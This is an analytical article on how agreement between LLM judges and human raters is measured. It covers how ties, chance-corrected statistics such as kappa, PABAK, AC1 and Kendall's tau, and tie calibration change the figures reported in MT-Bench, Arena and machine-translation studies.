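The win rates are close because the disagreements nearly cancel out. The LLM judge favored X more than the person did on 10 pairs and less on 9. The two judges picked opposite winners in three of the 10 and two of the 9, and in the rest one of them called a tie. With ties counted as half wins, the 10 pairs add 6.5 points to X's total and the 9 subtract 5.5, a net difference of one point out of 40. Similar win rates are therefore weak evidence that a judge agrees with people about particular texts, which matters when someone uses the verdicts one at a time, for instance to choose which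 of two drafts to send.

### Where the 80% comes from

The MT-Bench study by Zheng and colleagues is the source of the usual claim that LLM judges agree with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. In the study, 58 people each judged the six models' answers to at least 20 of the 80 questions. The study defines agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges, such as GPT-4 and one of the 58 people, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. It counts a GPT-4 verdict as a tie if the verdict changed when the two answers swapped positions.

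| Judges | Turn | Exact agreement | Comparisons | Non-tie agreement | Comparisons |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 and a person | First | 66% | 1,343 | 85% | 859 |
| Two people | First | 63% | 721 | 81% | 479 |
| GPT-4 and a person | Second | 66% | 1,325 | 85% | 864 |
| Two people | Second | 67% | 707 | 82% | 474 |

The "over 80%" agreement in the study's abstract counts only non-tie verdicts. When ties are included, GPT-4 and a person gave different verdicts about a third of the time. GPT-4's small lead over the human figure disappears on the second turn, where two people gave exactly the same verdict slightly more often than GPT-4 and a person did.

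On a sample of 3,000 Arena votes, GPT-4 reached 64% exact and 87% non-tie agreement with the voters. GPT-3.5 reached 54% and 83%, and Claude 53% and 84%. The three judges are within four points of each other on non-tie agreement, but that figure covers 63% of the votes for GPT-4 and only about half for the other two, which called more ties or changed their verdicts more often after a swap.

When a person's verdict differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues also showed them GPT-4's explanation. People called the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their verdict in 34%. The explanations may have included something people had missed, or they may only have been well argued. Showing people an equally fluent case for their own choice would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

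Agreement depends as much on the systems being compared as on the judge. Non-tie agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the difference between two models' win rates grew. Some of these differences were very large. LLaMA-13B, the weakest of the six models, won at most about 15% of its comparisons in any question category.

Suppose a judge agrees with people on 70% of close pairs and 98% of distant ones. Its overall agreement is 70% if all the pairs are close, 84% if half are, and 91% if a quarter are. Adding a few weak systems to the comparison could therefore raise the figure by about 20 points, even though the judge is unchanged.

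The human figure depends on the pairs in the same way, so comparing LLM judges with it is fair only if they saw similar pairs. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support replies, compares agreement among its three LLM judges with agreement between people on MT-Bench. The judges agreed with each other exactly on more than 65% of verdicts, and on more than 80% with ties excluded, which the paper describes as comparable to the human figures. But the people on MT-Bench were comparing different systems on different questions, and agreement among LLMs does not measure their agreement with people. Exact agreement between *MindTailor*'s judges and human experts was 49% to 69%, and non-tie agreement was 58% to 77%. These figures are indirect because the experts rated and ranked the replies, and the researchers converted the results into wins, losses and ties.

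### Agreement between people as a yardstick

An LLM judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, and this does not require better judgement than theirs. Suppose that most people would prefer one particular text in each pair, and that each person gives this majority view 90% of the time, with independent errors. Leaving ties aside, two people agree when both give the majority view or both depart from it:

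0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

A judge that always gives the majority view agrees with any one person 90% of the time. Only that person's errors affect this figure, whereas both people's errors affect the agreement between two people.

More generally, if a judge gives the majority view with probability *j* and a person gives it with probability *h*, they agree with probability

*jh* + (1 − *j*)(1 − *h*).

On the first turn of MT-Bench, two people agreed on 81% of non-tie pairs, which corresponds to an *h* of about 0.89. GPT-4 agreed with people on 85%, which corresponds to a *j* of about 0.94. Even a perfect *j* of 1 would have produced only 89% agreement. These numbers are rough because the formula treats all pairs as equally hard, but they suggest that much of the remaining disagreement came from differences between people, which no judge could have removed.

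*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proves a related result for a test that leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well the LLM and that annotator each match the remaining annotators. If the test measures this by counting identical labels, the optimal judge predicts the majority vote on every item.

Many human disagreements may reflect differences in taste rather than errors. If most people prefer a friendly notice to a terse one, a judge that always sides with the majority will always choose wrongly for readers who prefer the terse one. High agreement shows that a judge's preferences are typical, which is useful for a general ranking but less useful for a product with unusual users.

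Many studies compare the judge with a majority label from several people, which raises the figure further. If three people each give the majority view 90% of the time, their majority label matches that view 97.2% of the time, because it differs only when at least two of them do. The table shows the expected agreement for three kinds of judge.

| Judge | With one other person | With the majority label of three other people |
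|---|---:|---:|
| A person who gives the majority view 90% of the time | 82% | 88% |
| An LLM that always gives it | 90% | 97% |
| An LLM that gives it 85% of the time | 78% | 83% |

The LLM in the last row gives the majority view less often than any of the people do. Yet its 83% agreement with the majority label is higher than the 82% agreement between two people, so comparing those two numbers would wrongly suggest that the LLM outperformed people. The fair comparison is with the 88% in the same column.

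*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured this effect on real labels. Three people coded each text, and the researchers compared the same LLM outputs with each person's label and with the majority label, which at least two people had chosen. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.08 higher on average with the majority label. Taking a majority vote across LLMs instead raised agreement with individual people by 0.07, so the gain comes from averaging, not from anything special about human labels.

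*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) found that, on 30 questions, LLM judges agreed more with the human majority than pairs of people agreed with each other. It warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable, for the reason given above. A researcher can avoid the problem by comparing the LLM with one person at a time, or by leaving out each person in turn and comparing both that person and the LLM with the majority of the others.

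### Cohen's kappa

Two judges can also agree by chance. If both pick X on most pairs, many of their verdicts will match even if they never read the texts. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now called *Cohen's kappa*, that compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if the judges voted independently at their own base rates.

In the example, the person prefers X on 40% of pairs and the LLM judge does so on 52.5%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would prefer X on 0.40 × 0.525 = 21% of pairs, both would prefer Y on 0.30 × 0.375 = 11.25%, and both would call a tie on 0.30 × 0.10 = 3%. They would therefore agree on 35.25% of pairs, slightly more than the one third expected if both used all three verdicts equally often.

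In general, let *a*<sub>c</sub> and *b*<sub>c</sub> be the shares of pairs on which the two judges give verdict *c*. Chance agreement is

*p*<sub>e</sub> = Σ *a*<sub>c</sub>*b*<sub>c</sub>.

Observed agreement *p*<sub>o</sub> can exceed chance by at most 1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>. Kappa is the fraction of that possible improvement that the judges achieve:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>)/(1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>).

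It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for anything worse. For the forty pairs,

κ = (0.525 − 0.3525)/(1 − 0.3525) ≈ 0.27.

On the 25 pairs without ties, the person prefers X on 14 and the LLM judge prefers it on 15, so chance agreement is (14 × 15 + 11 × 10)/25² = 51.2%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.512)/(1 − 0.512), or about 0.59. Keeping or dropping ties therefore changes kappa even more than it changes raw agreement, so kappa, like percentage agreement, should be labeled as with or without ties.

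The maximum possible kappa can also be below 1. The person called 12 ties and the LLM judge only 4, so they had to disagree on at least eight pairs. With these base rates, exact agreement cannot exceed 80% and kappa 0.69.

A related measure, Fleiss' kappa, works for any number of judges. With two judges, it is usually close to Cohen's kappa but not identical, because it pools the judges' base rates while Cohen's keeps them separate. On the forty pairs, Fleiss' kappa is 0.25 and Cohen's is 0.27. Itzhak and colleagues use Fleiss' kappa for pairs of LLM judges and describe it as equivalent to Cohen's in that case, despite this difference.

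*Judge's Verdict* (2025) compares LLM judges against the kappa among human raters. It adds the judges to groups of human raters on 1,994 items and calls a judge "human-like" if its agreement with people falls within the human range, or "super-consistent" if its agreement is above that range. A super-consistent judge may simply stay closer to the majority view than any one person does.

### When one verdict dominates

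Kappa can be very low even when two judges agree on almost every pair. This happens when nearly all the verdicts favor the same system, as when one system is far better than the other. The table shows three invented sets of 100 pairs, without ties. In each set, the two judges agree on 90 pairs, and on the other ten each judge picks each system five times.

| Both prefer X | Both prefer Y | Disagree | Cohen's kappa | PABAK | Gwet's AC1 |
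|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 85 | 5 | 10 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

In the last row, each judge prefers X on 95 pairs, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, slightly higher than the 90% observed. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) adds that kappa becomes unstable when observed and chance agreement are this close, because a few different verdicts can change it substantially.

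Such cases are common in practice. *ComplexIF* (2026) used LLM judges to decide whether answers met particular requirements, and about 90% of the judged items passed. Pairs of judges agreed on 93% to 95% of these items, but chance alone would have produced about 85% agreement, so kappa was only 0.53 to 0.64. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, but the study reports a kappa of 0.00 for both. The second zero must be a software convention, because when both raters give every model the same score, kappa is 0/0, which is undefined.

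One alternative is PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa. It replaces the judges' actual base rates with equal shares for every possible verdict. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) gives the formula for *k* verdicts:

PABAK = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − 1/*k*)/(1 − 1/*k*).

With two verdicts, PABAK equals 2*p*<sub>o</sub> − 1. It is therefore raw agreement on another scale and adds no information for a reader who knows *p*<sub>o</sub> and *k*. *Reading Between The Lines* treats a PABAK of 0.70 as strong agreement, which means 85% raw agreement with two verdicts but 80% with three.

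The other common alternative is AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed in 2001. If *m*<sub>c</sub> is the average of the two judges' shares for verdict *c*, its chance agreement is

*p*<sub>e</sub> = [1/(*k* − 1)] Σ *m*<sub>c</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>c</sub>).

AC1's estimate of chance agreement falls as one verdict becomes more common, while kappa's rises. AC1's chance term therefore depends on the base rates, although *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) describes it as independent of them. When verdicts are balanced, as they are here, the choice between PABAK, AC1 and kappa makes little difference. On the forty pairs, PABAK is 0.29, AC1 is 0.31 and kappa is 0.27. Without ties, they are 0.60, 0.61 and 0.59.

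Zhao and colleagues report raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 for their human annotators and omit kappa, because they built their test sets so that most correct verdicts would be the same. Omitting kappa is reasonable for checking whether two people read the instructions alike, but riskier for testing an LLM judge. In the third set in the table, a program that answered "X" every time would match the person on 95 pairs. Its AC1 would be 0.95 and its PABAK 0.90, but its kappa would be zero.

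*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) reviews the debate and cites simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than kappa did. It also cites a warning by Vach and Gerke that AC1 can't simply be substituted for kappa, because it models chance differently. In the third set, the person preferred Y on five pairs and the judge missed all five, so kappa's low value there is not really a malfunction. The set contains too few such pairs to conclude much more.

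In head-to-head comparisons, the skew can depend on how the researcher labels the verdicts. Suppose the two texts in each of the third set's 100 pairs appeared in random order, and the researcher records "first text better" or "second text better" instead of "X better" or "Y better". Each label then applies to about half the verdicts, so chance agreement is about 50% and kappa rises from −0.05 to 0.80, although no verdict has changed.

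Knowing that X is usually better is enough for a high kappa when the labels are positions, but it earns a judge no credit when they are system names, because the judge then has to identify the prompts on which Y wins. A study of two systems should probably report kappa with system names, while position labels make more sense for a mixture of many systems.

Norman and colleagues found an extreme case in RewardBench, a collection of pairs in which one answer is known to be preferred. The usual loading program always puts the preferred answer first, so the correct label is always "A" and kappa is zero for every judge, however good. After they randomised the positions, the same judges' kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

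### A test of 21 judges

The same study has the largest recent set of kappas on MT-Bench. In it, Norman and colleagues compared 21 LLM judges with human labels on 2,391 pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, with raw agreement of 84.9%. With both measures on a 100-point scale, every judge's raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than its kappa, a gap they call "kappa deflation".

They explain the gap by chance. MT-Bench has three balanced labels, they argue, so two judges would agree about a third of the time by luck, and raw agreement of 80% to 85% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. The kappa formula makes this easy to check. Solving it for chance agreement gives

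*p*<sub>e</sub> = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − κ)/(1 − κ),

and for Gemini 3.1 Pro that is (0.849 − 0.511)/(1 − 0.511), or about 69%. The other judges' figures imply 66% to 72%.

Balanced labels cannot produce chance agreement as high as 69%. If people use three labels equally often, chance agreement is one third, however often the judge uses each one. Raw agreement of 84.9% would then give a kappa of 0.77 rather than 0.51. With two balanced labels, kappa would be 0.70. For chance agreement to reach 69% with two labels, both judges would have to favor the same label, each using it on about 81% of pairs.

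More likely, the two numbers cover different pairs. Norman and colleagues calculated raw agreement only on pairs where the person chose a winner, but kappa appears to cover all pairs, including ties. Suppose people called 15% of the pairs ties, the judge never called a tie, and the remaining human verdicts split evenly between the two positions. Agreement over all pairs would be 0.849 × 0.85 = 72%, chance agreement would be 42.5%, and kappa would be about 0.52. This is close to the reported 0.511 and doesn't require unusual base rates.

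So part of the "deflation" probably comes from putting the ties back, and only part from correcting for chance. The study also wrongly states that balanced labels raise chance agreement, when in fact they lower it. The gap is smaller on RewardBench, at about 10 points on average, mostly because judges agree with the labels more often there. With two balanced labels, the gap is 1 − *p*<sub>o</sub>, so a judge with 95% agreement has a gap of 5 points.

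The study's advice to report kappa beside raw agreement is still sound, as long as both cover the same pairs. Its 21 kappas ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench but from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively right. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, so a judge that shares people's tastes may still be poor at finding mistakes.

### Newer votes, lower agreement

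MT-Bench's human labels date from 2023 and compare models that were often far apart in quality. On Arena votes from 2025, current judges do much worse. Han and Kim report a median kappa of only 0.22 for their five judges, using left and right as the labels. They excluded tie votes, so if the remaining votes split evenly between left and right, chance agreement depends only on the judge's tie rate. That makes it possible to estimate the raw agreement behind each kappa, as in the last two columns.

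| LLM judge | Cohen's kappa | Judge's ties | Exact agreement (estimated) | Non-tie agreement (estimated) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 15% | 60% | 70% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 18% | 57% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 13% | 56% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 12% | 55% | 63% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 22% | 42% | 54% |

GPT-4's non-tie agreement with Arena voters was 87% in 2023, on a sample that included models as weak as Dolly-12B and LLaMA-13B. Han and Kim's nine systems were all strong models of 2025, and differences between such systems are harder for both voters and judges to detect. The higher 2023 figure therefore does not show that judges have become worse.

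Each battle also has only one vote, so Han and Kim's data cannot show how often a second visitor would have agreed with the first. If Arena visitors give the majority view only 70% of the time, no judge could do better than Flash-Lite's 70%, but if they give it 85% of the time, there is a lot of room for improvement.

Voter noise seems to be a large part of the problem. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the Arena team in which twelve LLM judges compared answers from 1,460 battles in 2026. Even where all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. In Han and Kim's own data, on battles where none of three cheap judges called a tie, all three picked the answer the voter had rejected 15.8% of the time. If each judge had disagreed with the voter independently, this would have happened only 3.5% of the time.

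These numbers may reflect visitors who vote carelessly or have unusual taste, and so disagree with every competent judge at once, or they may reflect a preference that LLMs share and most people do not. Han and Kim lean somewhat towards the first explanation because the three judges hardly ever shared a wrong conclusion about which system was better, and noise in single votes averages out in those comparisons. Collecting two or three human votes on each battle would settle the question much better than adding another LLM judge.

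Combining several LLM judges helps only a little. A majority vote of Han and Kim's five judges had a kappa of 0.27, better than their average of 0.21 but worse than Flash-Lite alone. Ai and colleagues, who used eight judges on answers containing advertisements, also found that the majority vote matched people less often than a single small model, Qwen3-8B, which they had trained on human preferences.

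## What ties do to an agreement count

Of the forty pairs, the person and the LLM judge picked the same winner in 20 and opposite winners in 5. Both called a tie in 1 pair, only the person did in 11, and only the LLM judge did in 3. These counts give 52.5% exact agreement and 80% non-tie agreement. Two other ways of treating ties give 70% and 71.4%.

### Four rules for the same forty pairs

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Agreement |
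|---|---|---:|
| A tie is a verdict like any other (exact agreement) | (20 + 1)/40 | 52.5% |
| Half credit when only one judge ties | (20 + 1 + 14/2)/40 | 70.0% |
| Only pairs where the person chose a winner, with LLM ties as errors | 20/28 | 71.4% |
| Only pairs where both chose a winner (non-tie agreement) | 20/25 | 80.0% |

Exact agreement measures how often the LLM judge and the person give the same verdict, counting a tie as its own verdict. It suits an editor who would treat a tie differently from a win, for instance by keeping both drafts.

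Half credit suits a researcher who will later count ties as half wins. If a tie gives X half a point, the two judges' points for X differ by an average of 0.3 per pair, and 1 − 0.3 gives the 70% agreement.

The 71.4% is the share of the person's winners that the LLM judge also picked. This is the useful figure for someone who has to choose one of two drafts and doesn't care which one wins when they are equally good.

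Non-tie agreement is harder to use because it applies only when the person also has a preference, and a user who has only the LLM's verdict cannot know that. The LLM judge picked a winner on 36 pairs, and the person picked the same winner on 20 of them. That rate, 55.6%, is a better guide for such a user than the non-tie agreement of 80%.

The rules also differ in how they score a judge that never reads the texts:

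| Treatment of ties | The LLM judge | Always calls a tie | Always picks X |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exact agreement | 52.5% | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Half credit | 70.0% | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| Person chose a winner | 71.4% | 0% | 57.1% |
| Non-tie agreement | 80.0% | undefined | 57.1% |

Under the half-credit rule, a judge that always calls a tie scores only five points below the actual judge, so a score of 70% is much less impressive than it sounds.

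### The ceiling on exact agreement

The person called a tie on 12 of the 40 pairs. If the LLM judge had never called a tie, it would have disagreed with the person on all 12, so its exact agreement could not have exceeded 28/40, or 70%, even if it had picked the same winner as the person on every other pair.

In general, if people tie on a share *t*<sub>h</sub> of pairs and the LLM judge ties on a share *t*<sub>m</sub>, then

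exact agreement ≤ 1 − |*t*<sub>h</sub> − *t*<sub>m</sub>|.

If one judge calls ties more often than the other, some of its ties must fall on pairs where the other picks a winner. The share of such pairs is at least the difference between the two tie rates. An exact agreement of 60% therefore means different things in different studies. If people tie on 30% of pairs and the LLM judge never does, 60% agreement means that the LLM judge picked the same winner as people on 60 of every 70 pairs where people chose one, or 86%.

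A judge with a low tie rate may still be able to detect when two texts are equally good. Suppose that on some pair, 40% of readers would prefer X, 25% would prefer Y and 35% would call a tie. X is the verdict most likely to match a randomly chosen reader. A judge that predicted such shares perfectly and maximized exact agreement would call a tie only when a tie was the most common answer. Under half credit, the best verdict on this pair is a tie, which scores 0.35 + 0.65/2 = 0.675 on average, while X scores 0.40 + 0.35/2 = 0.575.

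### What disappears with the ties

On the 2023 Arena votes, GPT-4 and Claude looked almost equally good in non-tie agreement, at 87% and 84%, but their exact agreement was 64% and 53%. Multiplying the percentages that Zheng and colleagues reported by the numbers of votes gives a rough breakdown:

| Outcome | GPT-4 | Claude |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge and voter picked the same winner | 55% | 40% |
| They picked opposite winners | 8% | 8% |
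| Both tied | 9% | 13% |
| Only one of them tied | 28% | 39% |

GPT-4 and Claude contradicted voters equally often, but GPT-4 picked the voter's winner on 15 more of every 100 votes. Many of Claude's ties were pairs on which its verdict changed when the answers swapped places. Non-tie agreement excludes these pairs, so Claude's inconsistency helped its score by removing pairs it might have got wrong.

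The same thing happened on a larger scale in a test of search results. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), four small open models chose the more relevant of two passages for a search query. Human assessors had already graded the passages, and the researchers paired only passages from different quality classes, so every pair had a correct winner. The models could not call a tie, so every recorded tie is a choice that changed when the passages swapped positions.

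The table gives the results on queries from 2019. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the expected accuracy if each model had judged every pair only once, in random order.

| Model | Right in both orders | Tie | Wrong in both orders | Accuracy without ties | Accuracy from one random order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-4B | 50.4% | 43.7% | 5.9% | 89.5% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.6% | 32.0% | 10.4% | 84.7% | 73.6% |
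| Mistral-7B | 56.5% | 35.6% | 7.9% | 87.8% | 74.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 50.6% | 45.4% | 4.0% | 92.7% | 73.3% |

Gemma was right in both orders on barely half of the pairs, but its accuracy rises to 89.5% when ties are dropped. Dropping ties also changes the ranking of the models. Qwen has the highest accuracy without ties and Llama the lowest, but Llama was right in both orders most often, and Qwen only slightly more often than Gemma. The last column puts all four models within about two points of each other. It is equivalent to giving half credit for a tie, because a contradictory pair is right in one order and wrong in the other, so a single reading gets it right half the time.

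Yu and colleagues interpret the ties as a failure to detect the difference in quality, and conclude that the models are accurate when they express a clear preference. Their confidence data make this doubtful. On about 75% of the tied pairs, the model made opposite choices in the two orders, each with a probability above 0.95, which looks more like strong position bias than indecision.

### A judge that almost never ties

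Most current judges have the opposite problem when they compare two texts directly: they rarely call ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 judged 5,103 battles from Search Arena, a version of Arena for models that search the web. Visitors had called a tie or rejected both answers in about 32% of these battles. GPT-4.1 called a tie in 4.25%, although its prompt told it to do so if the answers cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information.

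Their confusion matrix, which counts battles by the visitor's verdict and the judge's, shows that both preferred the first model in 1,137 battles and the second in 1,161. They picked opposite winners in another 1,102. Visitors chose a winner in 3,475 battles, so GPT-4.1 must have called a tie in only about 75 of those. Most of its roughly 217 ties, about 142, were therefore in battles that visitors had also called ties.

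By these counts, exact agreement was about 48%, against a ceiling of 72%. GPT-4.1 picked the visitors' winner in 66% of the pairs that had one, and its non-tie agreement was 68%. The last two figures are close because GPT-4.1 rarely called a tie on those pairs.

The researchers' main method was a different one. GPT-4.1 listed the facts that a good answer should contain and checked which of them each answer supported, which gave each answer a score. A difference of 0.07 or less counted as a tie. Compared with GPT-4.1's direct verdicts, this method found fewer of the visitors' winners but also reversed fewer:

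| Result where the visitor chose a winner | GPT-4.1's direct verdict | Fact scores |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same winner | 66% | 54% |
| Opposite winner | 32% | 24% |
| Tie | 2% | 23% |
| Agreement without ties | 68% | 70% |

Direct comparison is 12 points ahead if ties count as errors and 2 points behind if they are dropped. Which method is better depends on whether picking the wrong winner is worse than picking none, and neither percentage measures that.

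### Two ways of reporting ties in 2026

Ai and colleagues kept ties as a third answer in their advertisement test because readers may not care where the advertisement appears. The eight leading models matched the human verdict on 44% to 50% of comparisons. People called a tie on about 20% of comparisons when the advertisement carried a "sponsored" label and 17% when it did not, as calculated from the study's separate accuracy figures for comparisons where people picked a winner and those where they called a tie.

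The breakdown changes the meaning of the study's main result, that a small model trained on human preferences outperformed every leading model. The table covers unlabelled advertisements, and its middle column is calculated from the published figures.

| Judge | Exact agreement | Human winners found | Human ties found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.3% | 60.0% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.9% | 52.3% | 38.2% |
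| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.7% | 52.3% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 55.8% | 56.4% | 52.5% |

GPT-5.4 identified more of the human winners than the trained model did, but the trained model had higher overall agreement because it identified about half of the ties. GPT-5.4 identified almost none, even though the prompt told it to answer "tie" when it was uncertain. Finding more winners does not make GPT-5.4 the better judge, since a model that rarely answers "tie" has more chances to name the right winner. How to read this table depends on whether the judge is needed to choose between two versions or to detect when placement makes no difference.

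*MindTailor* reports both exact and non-tie agreement, which is good practice, but it is hard to tell where its ties come from. Its three LLM judges compared each pair of emotional-support replies six times, three times in each order, and their published tie rates are all below 0.5%. With so few ties, exact and non-tie agreement between two judges should be nearly identical, but GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed on 66% of pairs when ties were counted and 82% when they were excluded.

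A gap that large is possible only if at least one of the two judges tied on about a fifth of the pairs. Most likely, the agreement analysis combined the six answers into one verdict and recorded an even split as a tie, while the published tie rates count single answers. If so, a tie means something different in each set of figures.

### Kendall's tau and its variants

Machine translation researchers met these problems years before LLM judges became common. They test automatic metrics (programs that score translations) by checking whether a metric ranks translations as people do. The usual measure is Kendall's tau. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) shows that its many variants differ mainly in how they treat ties.

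Every variant starts from pairs of translations. A pair is *concordant* if the person and the metric rank it the same way and *discordant* if they rank it in opposite ways. If either gives both translations the same score, the pair is neither. The variants use five counts, which have exact equivalents in the forty pairs:

| Symbol | Meaning | Forty pairs |
|---|---|---:|
| *C* | Concordant pairs | 20 |
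| *D* | Discordant pairs | 5 |
| *T*<sub>h</sub> | Tied only by the person | 11 |
| *T*<sub>m</sub> | Tied only by the metric (here, the LLM judge) | 3 |
| *T*<sub>hm</sub> | Tied by both | 1 |

The Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a yearly competition for metrics, has changed its formula several times. In the table, *N* is the total number of pairs, and three of the variants have names that include the year WMT's organisers introduced them.

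| Variant | Formula | Use at WMT | Forty pairs |
|---|---|---|---:|
| τ<sub>a</sub> | (*C* − *D*)/*N* | none | 0.38 |
| τ<sub>b</sub> | (*C* − *D*)/√[(*C* + *D* + *T*<sub>h</sub>)(*C* + *D* + *T*<sub>m</sub>)] | 2021–2022 | 0.47 |
| τ<sub>10</sub> | (*C* − *D* − *T*<sub>m</sub>)/(*C* + *D* + *T*<sub>m</sub>) | 2010–2012, 2017–2020 | 0.43 |
| τ<sub>13</sub> | (*C* − *D*)/(*C* + *D*) | 2013 | 0.60 |
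| τ<sub>14</sub> | (*C* − *D*)/(*C* + *D* + *T*<sub>m</sub>) | 2014–2016 | 0.54 |

Some of these are the earlier agreement rules rescaled to run from −1 to 1. τ<sub>13</sub> is twice the non-tie agreement of 0.80, minus 1. τ<sub>10</sub> applies the same rescaling to 0.714, the agreement on pairs where the person chose a winner. τ<sub>14</sub> covers the same pairs as τ<sub>10</sub> but gives the metric half credit for a tie.

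None of the five gives credit when a metric and people both score a pair as tied. Deutsch and colleagues illustrate this with six translations that a person scores 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets all six ties right and puts one of the 15 pairs in the wrong order. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it ranks the nine untied pairs correctly but misses all six ties.

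| Measure | Metric with one reversed pair | Metric that misses six ties |
|---|---:|---:|
| τ<sub>a</sub> | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| τ<sub>b</sub> | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| τ<sub>10</sub>, τ<sub>13</sub> and τ<sub>14</sub> | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Pairwise accuracy with credit for ties | 0.93 | 0.60 |

Three of the variants give the second metric a perfect score. The last row is the measure that the researchers propose instead:

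accuracy = (*C* + *T*<sub>hm</sub>)/*N*.

This is exact agreement under another name. It gives the first metric 14 of 15 pairs and the second 9 of 15.

### Gaining from undefined correlations

WMT often calculated tau for each source sentence, over translations from about 15 systems, and then averaged the results. If a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, *C*, *D* and *T*<sub>h</sub> are all zero, and τ<sub>b</sub> becomes 0/0. In practice, the sentence dropped out of the average.

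A metric could therefore improve its average by tying on difficult sentences. Deutsch and colleagues demonstrated this with Metric-X, one of the best metrics in the 2022 competition. They divided its scores into a few equal-width ranges and gave all scores in a range the same value. Translations with similar scores now tied, so many hard sentences dropped out of the average. The average correlation rose by a large margin, although the new scores contained less information.

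Something similar affected the actual rankings, with no sign that anyone intended it. On English-to-German translation, the metric MaTESe ranked ahead of Metric-X, with a τ<sub>b</sub> of 0.281 against 0.270, but MaTESe's average covered 773 sentences and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X scored higher than MaTESe, at 0.296.

The older τ<sub>10</sub> had the opposite fault, since it penalised a metric's tie as heavily as a reversed pair. MaTESe scored −0.459 on τ<sub>10</sub>. Breaking all its ties at random would have raised its score to about 0.15, because a coin flip correctly orders half of the pairs that humans did not tie.

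Non-tie agreement for LLM judges has the same loophole as τ<sub>b</sub>. A judge that ties on every difficult pair is scored only on the easy ones, so the number of pairs scored matters as much as the percentage.

### Tie calibration

Giving credit for ties puts metrics with very fine scores at a disadvantage, because they almost never give two translations exactly the same value. In the English-to-German data, human judges scored the two translations equally in 53% of pairs, mostly because both were free of errors. Metric-X tied on only 0.7% of pairs, so its accuracy could not exceed about 48%. It reached 32.5%, while a dummy metric that tied on every pair reached 53.4%.

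*Tie calibration* solves this by treating small differences in score as ties. The method looks for the threshold *ε* that makes the metric agree with people most often:

1. Calculate the difference between the metric's two scores for every pair of translations, and sort the pairs by the size of the difference.
2. Start with *ε* = 0, so that only identical scores tie, and calculate the accuracy.
3. Raise *ε* to the next difference in the list, turn the pairs with that difference into ties and calculate the accuracy again.
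4. Continue to the end of the list and keep the *ε* with the highest accuracy.

Each new tie gains a point if the person also tied the pair and loses one if the metric had ranked the pair correctly. It changes nothing if the metric had ranked the pair the wrong way round. Applied to the metric that scored the six translations from 0 to 5, the search goes as follows:

| Threshold *ε* | New ties that the person also called | Correct rankings lost | Accuracy |
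|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | – | – | 9/15 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 10/15 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 10/15 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 9/15 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 7/15 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 6/15 |

The best threshold for one metric is 1 or 2, which raises its accuracy from 0.60 to 0.67. The other metric stays at 0.93 with a threshold of 0. Calibration therefore can't make a metric accurate if its scores differ as much between equal translations as between unequal ones.

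In the 2022 data, calibration moved Metric-X from eleventh place to first, with an accuracy of 60.5% at a threshold of 0.04. MaTESe, which already gave many identical scores, stayed at 58.2%. The method arguably favours metrics with fine scores, because they have many possible thresholds and coarse metrics have few. The threshold search also uses the same human scores that measure the accuracy, so the result is a best case.

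How much this matters depends on the data. Deutsch and colleagues applied the best threshold for another metric, BLEURT-20, from one year's data to another's. For English to German, accuracy changed by about 2% of its value. For Chinese to English, the threshold transferred badly, probably because people had tied on 23% of pairs in one year and 41% in the other. They argue that calibrating on the test data is still fair for comparing metrics, because it treats every metric the same way. That seems reasonable for a competition, but someone who plans to use a threshold on new texts should choose it on one part of the human verdicts and measure agreement on the rest.

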